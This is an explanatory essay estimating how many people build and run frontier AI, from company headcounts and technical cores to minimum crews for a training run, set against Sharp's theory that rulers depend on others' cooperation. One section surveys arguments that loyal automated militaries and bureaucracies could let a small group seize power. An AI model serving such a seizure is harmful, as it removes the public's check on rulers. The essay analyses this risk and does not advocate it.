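# How many people it takes to build and run frontier AI

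## Who builds and runs frontier AI, and why does the number matter politically?

Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI of its time, together with the systems that train and run it. The companies best known for it, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, employ only some of the people who make it possible. Others design the chips, manufacture them, build the chipmaking machines, or construct and operate the data centers. The number of people who do this work, and the number it needs, matter to politics as well as to industry. One long-standing theory holds that rulers' power depends on the cooperation they receive. AI may change whose cooperation they need.

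### From an answer back to the machine that printed the chip

When someone types a question into a chatbot, the question travels to a data center, a building or campus that houses thousands of computers with their power supply and cooling. Technicians there replace failed parts and monitor the power and temperature. Construction crews first had to pour concrete, install electrical systems, and set up generators and cooling, as Business Report's *Data centers face backlash, but unions are fighting for the jobs they create* describes.

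The computers run a model, which consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training produces. Researchers and engineers at an AI company design the model, prepare its data and supervise the training run, in which a large cluster of chips continuously adjusts the weights. They then test the model and write the software that delivers it to users. Once the weights exist, anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model, even if the people who trained it have left the company.

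The chips are accelerators, which perform the arithmetic of AI much faster than ordinary processors. Engineers at Nvidia, or at Google for its own TPU chips, design the circuits and check them in simulation. Their colleagues write the software that lets programmers use the chips (Nvidia's is called CUDA). Nvidia outsources manufacturing to fabs, factories that make chips on silicon wafers. The fab for the most advanced chips usually belongs to the Taiwanese company TSMC. Process engineers at the fab tune hundreds of manufacturing steps to raise the yield, the share of chips that work, while technicians keep the equipment running.

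The fab prints the finest patterns on a wafer with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, using machines that only ASML, a company in the Netherlands, supplies. Employees of ASML and its suppliers make the mirrors, lasers and mechanical parts, assemble the machines, and install and service them at the fabs. The people who assembled a machine may have finished years before a user's question arrives, whereas a data center technician may have restarted a server a minute before.

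### The dependence of rulers

The American political scientist Gene Sharp argued in *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle* (1990) that rulers depend on other people for all six sources of their power: authority, the number of people who obey, those people's skills and knowledge, their habits and beliefs about obedience, material resources, and the capacity to punish. Even punishment needs police officers and soldiers willing to inflict it. Rulers lose their power if workers stop working, officials don't carry out their instructions, and soldiers refuse to fire.

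Sharp called the groups that supply this power "pillars of support". *Pillars of Support*, a Commons Library guide for campaigners, quotes his definition and gives the usual examples, including the military, the police, civil servants, business leaders and the media. Helvey, a retired US Army officer who regarded Sharp as his mentor, turned the idea into a planning tool. His *On Strategic Nonviolent Conflict* (2004) advises opponents of a regime to work out which pillars it depends on most, since no regime depends on all of them equally. He particularly stressed skill, pointing out that an American president knows little or nothing about maintaining aircraft, collecting taxes or servicing communications networks, and that a government without people who know how to do these things would collapse.

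Sharp wrote that noncooperation must be widespread and last through repression. He thought its effect depends on how many people disobey, how many institutions join them, and how much the ruler needs them, so being indispensable does not guarantee that a group can bring down a ruler. He also thought that people without independent organizations are usually incapable of joint resistance, because the ruler can deal with them one by one. His account is hard to apply to the frontier AI workforce, which would be very small and perhaps very badly needed, because he did not say how far a ruler's need for a group can make up for its small size.

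Rulers can also look for substitutes. Helvey recalled that the governments of Burma in 1988 and China in 1989 brought in army units from outside the areas of unrest because they expected them to be more reliable than the local police and militia. He added that few government employees can openly oppose their employer until other pillars of support have clearly weakened, because their livelihoods depend on obeying.

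In this theory, people can cooperate without enthusiasm. *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power*, Brian Martin's review of Sharp's work, calls the theory a consent theory of power, in which both active support and passive acquiescence count as consent. An engineer who keeps the government's servers running is therefore part of a pillar, even if they have no opinion of the government.

### Would AI end the dependence?

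The worry that machines might free rulers from needing human helpers is older than modern AI. In *Reflections on Violence*, the political philosopher Hannah Arendt (1969) repeated a forecast that robot soldiers would make human soldiers obsolete "within a very few years". The date was badly wrong, but she had a reason to take the possibility seriously, because she held that even a totalitarian ruler needs a secret police and informers, and that only robot soldiers could change this.

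Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extended the argument from soldiers to the whole state. In their account, states serve their citizens partly because of elections, and partly because they cannot function without them. The second reason operates in autocracies too, and they suspect that it may be the more important of the two. It works through several channels:

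- Most governments live on taxes from their citizens' work, so they have reason to educate people and keep them productive. If AI did most of the work, its profits could supply the revenue instead.
- A government cannot antagonize its own security forces too far, because they might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual soldiers and officers can also refuse orders. Automated forces would weaken both restraints, and AI surveillance might let a state stop a protest before it grew.
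- Human officials and judges apply the law with discretion. AI systems, if their controllers succeeded in controlling them, would not build power bases of their own or object on grounds of conscience.

Their main historical evidence is rentier states, which are funded by oil or other external income. Such states need less from their citizens, and their citizens tend to take less part in politics. They expect competition between countries to push governments toward automation even if nobody plans to disempower the public. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) goes further and warns that loyal automated militaries and bureaucracies could help a small group seize power outright.

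The argument is conditional on AI replacing people across most of the economy and the state. The rentier state is only an analogy, since AI did not replace people there. The argument is mainly about the people AI would replace, and much less about those who would keep the AI working.

### The people the machines would still need

The obvious reply is that a ruler who replaced soldiers and officials with AI would still depend on the people who train the models, make the chips and run the data centers. These workers might become a new pillar of support, and a population the ruler no longer needed could still hope to act through them.

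Roger Berkowitz considered this reply in the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013). He granted that somebody must build, program and maintain drones, so no tyrant is fully autonomous. But he thought that programmers and electricians would find it far easier to justify their jobs than people whose job is to arrest and kill dissenters. If he is right, the ruler still depends on people, but they are less likely to refuse.

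In *Researchers United*, a Brookings commentary from early 2025, a venture capitalist took a more hopeful view. He argued that the scarcity of people who can advance the frontier gives them unusual power over their employers. AI staff had resisted military contracts, and when one company's board dismissed its chief executive, staff threatened to leave en masse and got him back. The threat to leave shows leverage, though the staff used it to restore a boss. He also concedes that leaders control the budgets, that perhaps no single employee could stop a release, and that others replace those who resign. Employees also have little formal say. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company that the co-founders control will hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, while a special class of stock for employees will carry votes only on certain limited matters.

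Some make the same argument about manual workers. Jacobin's *Workers Have a Secret Weapon Against the AI Build-Out* (2026) pointed to the gas turbines and power transformers that data centers need, which a small number of workers make at a few plants in the US South. Jacobin is a socialist magazine and hopes that these workers will use their leverage. Labor scholars call this kind of leverage positional power, the ability to disrupt others because of one's place in a chain of production.

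So far, though, the building trades have mostly supported data center construction. Associated Press' *Data center demand is making bedfellows of construction unions, tech industry* (2026) reported that unions whose members work on a huge number of data center projects have become allies of the technology companies. According to *Some Electricians Think Building Data Centers Is for Sellouts*, the electricians' union has called union labor "essential to the future of AI" as an argument for hiring its members. Business Report found that some unions threatened to withhold campaign support from politicians who oppose the projects. These workers know that the industry needs them, and they are using that to get more of the work.

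A ruler could encourage this. Kulveit and colleagues observe that rentier states use their income to keep elites and soldiers loyal. A small workforce is cheaper to keep loyal than a large one. Brookings put the pay of standout AI researchers at $5 million a year or more. At that rate, paying a thousand of them would cost $5 billion a year, which a large state could afford.

### Four different numbers

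Even if only a few thousand people build and run frontier AI, it doesn't follow that they could stop it, because "how many people" can mean at least four things. The four counts can differ widely, as they do in an imaginary glassworks that makes glass for lenses in a furnace that runs day and night. Operators tend the furnace, and two melt masters correct the recipe whenever a new delivery of sand differs from the last.

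| Measure | Meaning | At the glassworks |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount | Everyone the organization employs, whether or not the activity needs them | 200 |
| Minimum crew | The fewest people who could keep a stated activity going, at a stated quality, for a stated time | 22 to make lens glass for a year |
| Pool | Everyone, inside or outside the organization, who is able to do the work | 130 furnace operators and 6 melt masters in the whole country |
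| Replacement time | How long it takes to restore the activity after the people who did it have left | 3 months to train operators, 3 years to train melt masters |

The minimum crew depends heavily on what it must keep running, how well, and for how long, so a figure means little without those conditions. The furnace needs four operators at a time. A week has 168 hours, so covering it takes 4.2 crews working 40 hours each, or five allowing for holidays and illness. That makes 20 operators, and the two melt masters bring the total to 22. For a single weekend, eight people would be enough, working twelve-hour shifts in two crews of four. If the owner were content to make bottles, whose recipe matters less, he could run the furnace all year without the melt masters.

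If *A* people within the owner's reach can do a job that needs *M* of them, the job stops only when more than *A* − *M* refuse to work. Thirty people on the payroll can run the furnace, including some who have moved to other departments. The year's work needs 20 of them, so eleven must refuse before it falters. Keeping the furnace hot over a weekend takes only eight, so 23 must refuse to stop it then. If the owner can also hire ten operators from elsewhere, 21 must refuse to disrupt the year's work. The other 168 employees can neither run the furnace nor correct the recipe. If they all walked out, the furnace would keep producing glass until the owner ran short of supplies or customers.

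The melt masters differ because the works has two and needs both, so one refusal is enough to spoil the lens glass. Production may recover in weeks if one of the four melt masters who work elsewhere accepts an offer. Otherwise, the owner must train somebody, which may take longer than three years if both masters have gone. Much of what they know is tacit knowledge, skill gained through practice that documents do not fully record, and nobody would be left to teach it.

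A small minimum crew can therefore make each member valuable, but it also means the owner has fewer people to keep on his side. The workers are strongest where the minimum crew is small, few others can do the job, and replacements take years to train. Headcount measures none of these three things, but it is usually easier to find than any of them.

### Where the numbers come from

Company filings are the most reliable source for headcount. Companies that sell shares to the US public normally disclose how many people they employ, and Anthropic submitted its registration statement on October 26, 2026, ahead of its first public share sale. These figures are usually too large to use as a count of the people who build and run frontier AI, because they include salespeople, lawyers and recruiters. For a company like Google, the total also covers many businesses that have little to do with frontier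 AI. The figures can also be too small, because they leave out contractors and suppliers' employees.

Author lists are a more direct record of who worked on a model. AI companies sometimes publish a technical report with a new model and credit the contributors by name. The list may include people who helped for only a week and omit data workers, contractors and data center staff. Companies also differ in whom they credit, so a longer list does not necessarily mean a larger team. At best, the list shows how many people took part, rather than how many the project needed.

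Insiders can estimate the size of the pool directly, but their estimates are often loose. A Brookings author recalls an accomplished technologist telling him that maybe 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. The remark is second-hand and anonymous, and it does not define what "know how" covers. The author says the number has since grown. Someone making such an estimate probably counts the people he has met or heard of, which would make it too low. The estimate is also not a minimum crew size, since building a model could take more or fewer people than the number who know how.

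Job advertisements, online career profiles and official employment surveys cover far more people but describe each of them less well. An advertisement records a vacancy, and a company may use one to fill several posts or none. People write their own profiles and forget to update them. Titles such as "research engineer" or "member of technical staff" can cover very different work. Industry codes are even less specific. Anthropic files under 7372, the code for prepackaged software, as do companies that have never trained a model. Counts from these sources tend to overstate the pool because they include everyone with the right title, whether or not they can do the job.

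None of these sources measures a minimum crew or a replacement time. To estimate those, researchers have to look at shift rosters, training periods, and sudden mass absences such as strikes, mass resignations and epidemics. That evidence is scarcer, and it can understate the crew needed to operate safely for a year, because an employer may get through a short absence by postponing maintenance.

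## How many people work at the frontier AI companies?

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on September 30, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), which took the number from the company's registration filing. The figure is fairly reliable because investors can sue a company that misstates facts in such a filing.

The figure for OpenAI is older and less reliable. In March, the Financial Times cited two unnamed people as saying that the company had about 4,500 employees and wanted about 8,000 by the end of the year (relayed in Tetley, 2026, *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount this year, FT says*). Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI companies, warns that staff counts in the press may be months old when they appear.

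If OpenAI has hired at a steady pace since then, it had about 6,900 employees at the end of September and about 7,700 in early December. Its job advertisements fit this but don't confirm it. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) found that 21 chip-related openings made up 3% of OpenAI's list in early March, which implies about 700 openings. FirstIn's *OpenAI hiring trends*, a page that tracks job boards, showed 749 on August 21. OpenAI was evidently still recruiting widely, but some of those advertisements had been up for two or three years. Company accounts would be better evidence, but those reported in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026) cover only the British subsidiary, which had an average of 110 staff.

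| Company | Latest figure | Source | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About 5,300 on September 30, 2026 | Registration filing, through EconoTimes | High |
| OpenAI | About 4,500 in March 2026, with a plan for about 8,000 by year's end | Two unnamed people, through the Financial Times | Moderate for the count, low for the plan |
| Google DeepMind | More than OpenAI or Anthropic in 2025 | Epoch AI's collection of public reports | A ranking only, and a year old |

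Together, Anthropic and OpenAI therefore employ roughly 10,000 to 13,000 people. Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers would add considerably to that.

Headcounts are harder to compare when an AI developer is part of a larger company. In Epoch AI's *New AI Companies Data Hub* (2025), Google DeepMind, Google's main AI division, still had far more employees than OpenAI or Anthropic, though Anthropic has since tripled in size. But Google's own sales organization sells DeepMind's models, and Epoch AI points out that many of the support staff OpenAI has to employ have counterparts elsewhere in Google. Some of Google's AI staff may also work outside DeepMind. The same problem applies to Meta's AI groups, which belong to a much larger social media company, and to Alibaba, a leading Chinese developer. Epoch AI had not yet added Alibaba to its database for lack of data.

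### Contractors and data workers

Headcounts normally leave out contractors. An important group of these are data workers, who write sample answers, rate a model's replies and correct its mistakes for use in training. Epoch AI looks for full-time, permanent employees and tries to exclude part-time data contractors, but it acknowledges that companies do not all count the same way.

Denain and Hutcheson found 27 openings for human data work at xAI in March 2026. They found no dedicated labeling jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind, which also need a great deal of labeling but tend to outsource it or recruit less visibly. The same work can therefore add to headcount at xAI but not at OpenAI. The openings don't show how many data workers xAI already employs or how many work for the other companies' suppliers, so any total for the permanent staff has to exclude these workers.

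Anthropic also relies on outside companies for other work. In March it was recruiting people to direct the firms that design and build its data centers, and others to manage suppliers of training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practices. It has also kept its clerical staff small partly by outsourcing support requests, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026), a Chinese news account of Anthropic's study of its staff.

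### Growth since 2023

At the start of 2023, all of Anthropic's employees would have fitted into a large lecture room. The Information, a technology news site, reported on Anthropic's and OpenAI's growth that year.

| Date | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 85 | 375 |
| Late 2023 | 300 | 770 |
| End of 2024 | About 940 | – |
| March 2026 | – | About 4,500 |
| September 30, 2026 | About 5,300 | – |

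Anthropic's headcount more than tripled in both 2023 and 2024. According to Contrary Research, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in November 2024 that the company had grown from about 300 to 950 people in less than a year and had then deliberately slowed its hiring. His figure is very close to the one in the later filing, which is some reason to trust executives' statements about headcount when there is no better source. The slowdown did not last, and the company tripled again in the year to October 2026, according to the Chinese account of the staff study.

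Revenue grew much faster than staff. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, fourteen times as much as a year earlier. Headcount is therefore a poor guide to how much AI a company supplies. The gap between revenue and headcount may widen, since AI agents now do part of the staff's work.

### Nine months at the company

Fast hiring lowers median tenure, which is how long the employee in the middle of the range has been with the company. If nobody ever left, the median employee would have joined when the company was half its present size, so a company that doubled in the past six months would have a median tenure of six months, however old it is.

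The investor Paul Kedrosky put Anthropic's median tenure at roughly nine months in November 2026, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026) reported. Anthropic has not published a figure of its own that would confirm or correct his, but the growth figures allow a check. Half of 5,300 is 2,650. If the company tripled in the year to September, it had about 1,770 employees at the start of that year and added about 3,530. There are two simple ways in which it could have done so:

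- It added the same number each month, about 294. It then passed 2,650 nine months before the end of September.
- It grew by the same percentage each month. It then doubled in 12 × ln 2 / ln 3 months, or about 7.6, and most of the newcomers arrived late in the year.

People do leave, and this lowers the median further, because the company has to hire replacements as well as additional staff. The venture capital firm SignalFire, in *#2 AI Labs*, found that 80% of the people Anthropic had hired at least two years earlier were still there at the end of their second year. With steady percentage growth, the median tenure in years is

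ln 2 / (*g* + *d*)

where *g* is the yearly growth rate and *d* the yearly rate of departure, both continuously compounded. Tripling gives *g* = ln 3, or about 1.10. Keeping 80% over two years gives *d* = −ln 0.8 / 2, or about 0.11. The result is 0.57 years, just under seven months. With the same number of people added each month, departures reduce nine months to a little over eight.

Kedrosky's estimate is therefore about right, perhaps a month or two too high. But he also derived it from the company's age and growth, so it isn't independent evidence. OpenAI's workforce may be similarly new. If it reaches 8,000 employees by the end of the year, at least 3,500 of them, or 44%, will have joined since March.

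Few of the 5,300 people at Anthropic can have been there long, since at most 940 of them, or 18%, had joined by the end of 2024. If people left at the rate SignalFire found, that number is about 770. At most 300 have been there since 2023.

A company that can put 3,500 newcomers to work in a year can presumably replace many of its employees within months, as long as enough experienced people stay to teach the new ones. That probably reduces the leverage of many employees but gives more to those few hundred experienced people, who may be much harder to replace. Kedrosky also suggests that early and recent hires have different financial interests, because the recent ones received their stock at much higher prices. He gives no figures, but such a division could make it harder for the staff to act together.

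Most of the newcomers are not beginners. In their staff study, *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that junior positions make up a shrinking share of technical hiring. The share fell from 27% in early 2025 to 9% in 2026, according to 华尔街见闻, and junior employees now make up 14% of the technical staff, down from 21%. Someone with nine months at Anthropic may well have spent years doing similar work elsewhere.

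### What they all do

Job openings give some indication of how the staff divide by function, though they describe the people a company wants rather than the people it has. Denain and Hutcheson sorted the openings of March 2026 and compared them with those of a year before:

| Share of openings | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and related work, a year earlier | 17% | 18% |
| Sales and related work, March 2026 | 31% | 28% |
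| Of which helping customers adopt AI | 11% | 17% |
| Research, March 2026 | 12% | 7% |

Sales was the largest category at both companies. Many of the sales jobs require engineers, who get the product working in customers' businesses but aren't needed to keep the model running.

*What frontier AI labs are actually building*, an anonymous analysis of job advertisements from May 2026, found almost the same share of OpenAI's openings in sales (29%, or 195). It also counted 70 in model infrastructure, 60 in hardware and chips, and 58 in trust and safety. The smaller categories are less dependable. Two months earlier, Denain and Hutcheson had found 43 hardware openings, with 21 for chips, 15 for a consumer device and seven for robotics. The difference could reflect new vacancies or a different way of sorting them.

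Trust and safety teams mostly deal with misuse of the product. The researchers who study whether the models themselves are safe are a separate and probably smaller group. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which suggests a few hundred at most. The number depends heavily on whose work counts as safety.

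### The technical core

The technical core, meaning the people who develop, train, test and secure the models and keep them running, can be roughly estimated by subtracting three groups from the headcount. The first is sales staff, whose share of employees probably lies between sales' shares of job openings in the two years, because much of the current staff joined during that time. The second is everyone else in a nontechnical job, such as lawyers, recruiters and accountants, assumed to be 15% to 25% of the total. The third is technical staff who work on things other than the models, such as customer products and internal tools. Subtracting them is assumed to leave between one third and two thirds of the technical staff in the core.

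| Step | Anthropic, low | Anthropic, high | OpenAI, low | OpenAI, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount | 5,300 | 5,300 | 4,500 | 8,000 |
| Sales and related work | −31% | −17% | −28% | −18% |
| Other nontechnical work | −25% | −15% | −25% | −15% |
| Technical staff | 2,330 | 3,600 | 2,120 | 5,360 |
| Share in the core | One third | Two thirds | One third | Two thirds |
| Technical core | 780 | 2,400 | 710 | 3,570 |

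The estimate for the two companies together is about 1,500 to 6,000 people, or 15% to 45% of their combined headcount. The range is wide mainly because the last step has the least evidence and because OpenAI's current size is uncertain.

The research openings provide a check on the lower end. If researchers made up the same share of the staff as of the openings, Anthropic would have about 640 and OpenAI between 320 and 560. The true numbers are probably higher, because both companies have recently been recruiting heavily for sales, which lowers research's share of the openings. Adding the engineers who run the training clusters and serve the models to users would bring the total for the two companies to at least 1,500, so a core much smaller than that is unlikely. The people in this core work on several models and on a good deal of research that may never go into one, and a single training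 run needs only some of them.

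## How many people does one frontier training run need?

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) credits 24 people with "training run babysitting", which means watching the run and restarting it when it stops. The report is old, but it is still an unusually useful record of who does what in a frontier run because it sorts the names by task. Meta and DeepSeek later gave much less detail. The report lists 68 different people under the headings for training the basic text model. Of the 24 babysitters, 23 also had another job under those headings, such as preparing data or writing cluster software, so OpenAI evidently had no separate crew of operators.

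### The steps of a run

A run starts with data. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, trained a recent model on 45 trillion tokens, which are mostly words or pieces of words, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026). Engineers collect the data, remove duplicates and junk, and decide how much of each kind the model will see. For its Llama 3 models, Meta gave this job to a separate team with strong incentives to keep test questions out of the training data, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Grattafiori, Dubey and colleagues, 2024). Lawyers take part too. Two of the 36 people OpenAI credited for GPT-4's data are also listed under "Legal".

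Researchers choose the network's architecture, or design, and settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each batch of data changes the weights. Testing every idea at full size would cost far too much, so they train many small models and extrapolate from the results. In Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*, a researcher who has trained open models at the institute Ai2 argued that companies can easily put more people on data collection and evaluation, but that doing the same for the final decisions about architecture and data seemed impossible.

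Other engineers write the software that makes thousands of accelerator chips work as one computer. They divide the model and the data among the chips, which must constantly exchange results. Meta's engineers rewrote parts of Nvidia's communication library for Llama 3 because the original was too slow on a large network. Someone also has to find chips that return wrong answers without failing outright, a task OpenAI called "hardware correctness".

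The period around the launch is especially difficult. OpenAI prepared for about a year before it began training GPT-4.5 and still started with unresolved problems, according to Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a machine-generated summary of a discussion among people who trained the model. The new hardware failed often at first and less often later. During a run, engineers watch many signals, including the loss, a measure of the model's errors that should fall steadily. They also make changes along the way. Meta's researchers, for example, added more non-English text, mathematics and recent web pages to the data during Llama 3's run.

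This first phase, called pretraining, produces a model that can continue a text but is not yet a good assistant. In post-training, researchers train it on sample answers and then adjust it toward answers that people prefer or that pass automatic checks. Meta did this in six rounds for Llama 3 and collected new human judgments for each. Researchers evaluate the model throughout. For Tülu 3, a post-training project, the Ai2 team tested about 1,000 saved versions and competing models. OpenAI had more than 50 outside experts try to make GPT-4 misbehave.

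| Step | People OpenAI credited for GPT-4 | When the work happens |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 36 | All year |
| Architecture and optimization | 15 | All year, with a deadline before each run |
| Cluster software and hardware checks | 25 | All year, most intensely around the launch |
| Watching and repairing the run | 24 | Day and night while the run lasts |
| Post-training | 23 core contributors | Almost continuously |
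| Evaluation | 14 core contributors | Almost continuously |

The first four rows cover the text model only, and the same person can appear in several rows. Only the watch has to run around the clock. If everyone else stopped for a week, the run would probably carry on, but the next model would be late.

### How much of the repair is automatic

In most large runs, all the chips work in step, so one broken chip can stop thousands of others. The run must then restart from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of its state. When Meta trained its 2022 model OPT-175B on 992 chips, it recorded more than 40 interruptions in two weeks, according to *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024). Developers usually restarted such runs by hand because commonly used software could not recover on its own, as *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the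 Datacenter* (2024) explains.

Some smaller teams continued to handle failures by hand. The developers of the Salamandra models had to resubmit the job themselves after every error (*Salamandra Technical Report*, 2025). The team training K2, a 65-billion-parameter model, kept four spare servers beside the 60 in use and swapped one in whenever the hardware failed. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports hardware problems almost every week.

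Meta had automated most of this by the time it trained Llama 3. Over a 54-day period, training on 16,384 chips was interrupted 466 times. Meta had planned 47 of these interruptions, mostly for maintenance. The other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours, and Meta attributed 78% of those to known or suspected hardware faults. Yet the run needed significant manual intervention only three times, and it spent more than 90% of the period on useful training. There may have been many smaller manual jobs, and the count of three doesn't cover the work of writing the automation or replacing the broken servers.

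A newer Meta log gives a better idea of what is left for people to do. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) classifies 678 unexpected interruptions to a job on about 32,000 chips. It reports 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers. With eight chips to a server, that is about nine a day, so the log covers roughly 74 days. Automation again handled most of the interruptions well.

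The hard cases were 37 numerical faults, in which chips kept working but produced wrong numbers. Engineers traced all 37 to seven servers, but the investigations took from several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighboring parameters out of two trillion had jumped by more than ten million. Google estimated that this kind of silent error also occurred every week or two while it trained Gemini, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026).

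The three Meta runs had about 2.9, 0.47 and 0.29 interruptions a day per thousand chips, but clusters have grown faster than this rate has fallen. Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 chips, or 80 a day, which a crew could hardly handle by hand. Restarting the whole run takes ten minutes each time, which would leave only 44% of the time for training. They instead restart only the group of chips that contains the fault, which raises the share to 80%. A bigger cluster therefore needs better recovery software much more than it needs more people on watch.

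*The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), citing ByteDance's own work, reports that the company detected 38,236 explicit failures in three months on 9,600 chips. That is more than 400 a day on a smaller cluster than Llama 3's, so ByteDance must be counting much smaller faults, or faults in many separate jobs. It still reached 97% effective training time, so its software must have handled nearly all of them.

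### Retraining GPT-4 with five to ten people

In a discussion OpenAI released in April 2025, the GPT-4.5 team estimated that five to ten people could by then retrain GPT-4. GPT-4.5 took hundreds of people and almost all of the company's effort. GPT-4's credits list well over 200 people, though these include lawyers, designers and communications staff.

The estimate was a quick answer in conversation, and OpenAI did not say which tasks it covered. But it came from people who knew the system well, and it is plausible because such a team would inherit a finished dataset, code already used to train a larger model, and a cluster whose worst faults other people had fixed.

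A team repeating the run would also know the answers to questions that the original team had to work out. During GPT-4.5's run, engineers struggled with several seemingly unrelated errors and voted on the likely cause. The option with the fewest votes was correct: a bug in a simple summation function in PyTorch, the public software the run used. Fixing it resolved all the errors. A team repeating the run would start with that fix. It could also compare its loss with the original curve, whereas the GPT-4.5 team had to judge from noisy signals whether the run was going well.

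GPT-4 was two years old by April 2025, so the estimate does not mean that ten people could have matched the best models at the time. A company also seldom has a reason to repeat a run exactly, because it can use the original weights if it still has them.

Pushing the frontier takes ten times the resources of repeating well-documented work, according to a rule of thumb from Interconnects. Tülu 3 had more than 20 authors and took from mid-July to late November 2024, but two to four engineers could apply the same methods afterward. Most new models fall somewhere in between. For example, DeepSeek changed V4.1-Flash's architecture considerably but used no new algorithms in post-training, where it put its effort into the data.

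### Counting names in technical reports

| Model | Names credited | What the list covers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 68 for text pretraining, well over 200 in all | Every step, by task |
| Llama 3 (2024) | 236 core contributors and about 320 others | A family of models, with image, video and speech experiments |
| DeepSeek-V4 (June 2026) | 270 in research and engineering, 48 in business and compliance | Two models |
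| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (September 2026) | About 465 in research and engineering, about 125 in business and compliance | One model |

The two DeepSeek lists are a good reason not to rely much on such totals. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a main model with 1.6 trillion parameters. V4.1-Flash has about a third as many, yet its list of researchers and engineers is over 70% longer. Some of the extra people may have worked on V4.1-Flash's ability to process images, but a likelier explanation is that DeepSeek had been hiring and credits nearly everybody. Six names listed under research and engineering for V4 are listed under business and compliance for V4.1-Flash, so even the line between technical and other staff is not firm. Ten of the people on the V4 list had already left the team.

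Meta was more careful about whom it listed as a contributor to Llama 3. Core contributors had worked on the project for at least two thirds of its duration, and the others for at least a fifth. If everyone worked full time while on the project, the team averaged between 220 and 450 people. That range still overstates the team for a single run, because the project produced several models. Google lists contributors more loosely. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Aagnes, Abdelhamed and colleagues, 2026) lists Demis Hassabis, who heads all of Google DeepMind, alphabetically among the other contributors to an open model.

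The same lists leave out people the run depended on. OpenAI thanked Microsoft for designing and managing GPT-4's infrastructure but did not name the staff who did it. Meta trained Llama 3 on millions of human instructions and judgments but does not credit, as a group, the people who supplied them. The lists also leave out the programmers who maintain open-source software such as PyTorch.

A narrower list may be a better guide to how many people it takes to develop something new. For o1, its first reasoning model, OpenAI named 21 "foundational contributors", separately from seven leaders and a longer list of core contributors. OpenAI did not define the term, but judging by the list, about 20 people did much of the early work.

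Small teams have also built open models. *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists eight core contributors among 38 authors, and one of the others, "IQuest Coder", is apparently the model itself. But IQuest-Coder-V1 is a specialized coding model, and Tülu 3 started from weights that Meta had already trained, so neither example shows that a few dozen people could build a general frontier model from scratch.

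DeepSeek-V4 is stronger evidence. DeepSeek says the model trailed the frontier by three to six months on reasoning tests. So 270 researchers and engineers, some of whom probably did little work on it, were enough to get close to the frontier.

### Working out a minimum crew

Suppose a company wants to complete one run, lasting about two and a half months, and turn the result into a usable model. The cluster already works, and the company has software that recovers from most failures. The estimate excludes data center technicians, data workers and suppliers' staff. It also leaves out any reduction in staff that AI agents might bring.

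| Role | Repeating a known run | New frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Watching the run, day and night | 5 | 10–15 |
| Cluster software and hardware faults | 2 | 13–25 |
| Architecture and small-scale tests | 0 | 8–15 |
| Data | 0 | 18–36 |
| Post-training | 2–4 | 12–23 |
| Evaluation | 1–2 | 7–14 |
| Total | 10–13 | 68–128 |

A repeat run probably needs only one person on duty at all times, which takes five people in shifts, like each post at the glassworks. The two specialists deal with the faults that automation can't. Meta's newer log lists seven bad servers in about 74 days. If each took three days to track down, one specialist could handle the 21 days of work, and the second covers absences. The post-training figure is Interconnects' estimate of two to four engineers, and the evaluation figure is a guess.

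Post-training mostly comes after pretraining, so the first seven people could do both if they have the right skills. That gives a crew of seven to 13, close to OpenAI's five to ten. A crew of five would probably have to rely on an alarm to wake someone at night instead of keeping a person on duty.

For a new model, the high figures below the first row come directly from OpenAI's GPT-4 credits. The low figures are half as large, because many people probably worked on the model only part of the time or did several jobs. The watch needs two or three people at once, since someone who can repair the cluster may be unable to tell whether the model is learning properly. The total counts some people twice, but it also leaves out specialists in images and other newer abilities, who were not part of GPT-4's text team.

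The result is roughly 70 to 130 people, five to 13 times as many as a repeat run needs. Interconnects' factor of ten falls within that range. The estimate could easily be too low for today's largest runs. DeepSeek's 270 people are a rough upper limit, at least for a company willing to be a few months behind and to learn from what its rivals publish.

Staff who refused to work would find it harder to stop a repeat of GPT-4's training run than the pretraining of a new text model. The repeat might take seven people, and OpenAI had 24 who had watched the original, so 18 of them, or three quarters, would have to refuse. Pretraining a new text model takes at least 39 people for data, architecture and cluster software, by the low figures. OpenAI credited 68 people for GPT-4's text pretraining, so 30 refusals, fewer than half, would leave it short. Fewer refusals might be enough, because this count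 assumes that any of the 68 could do any other's job, and a data engineer usually can't debug a network. But OpenAI could also bring in people from its other projects, which would raise the number of refusals needed.

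## How many people design AI chips and maintain the software that runs them?

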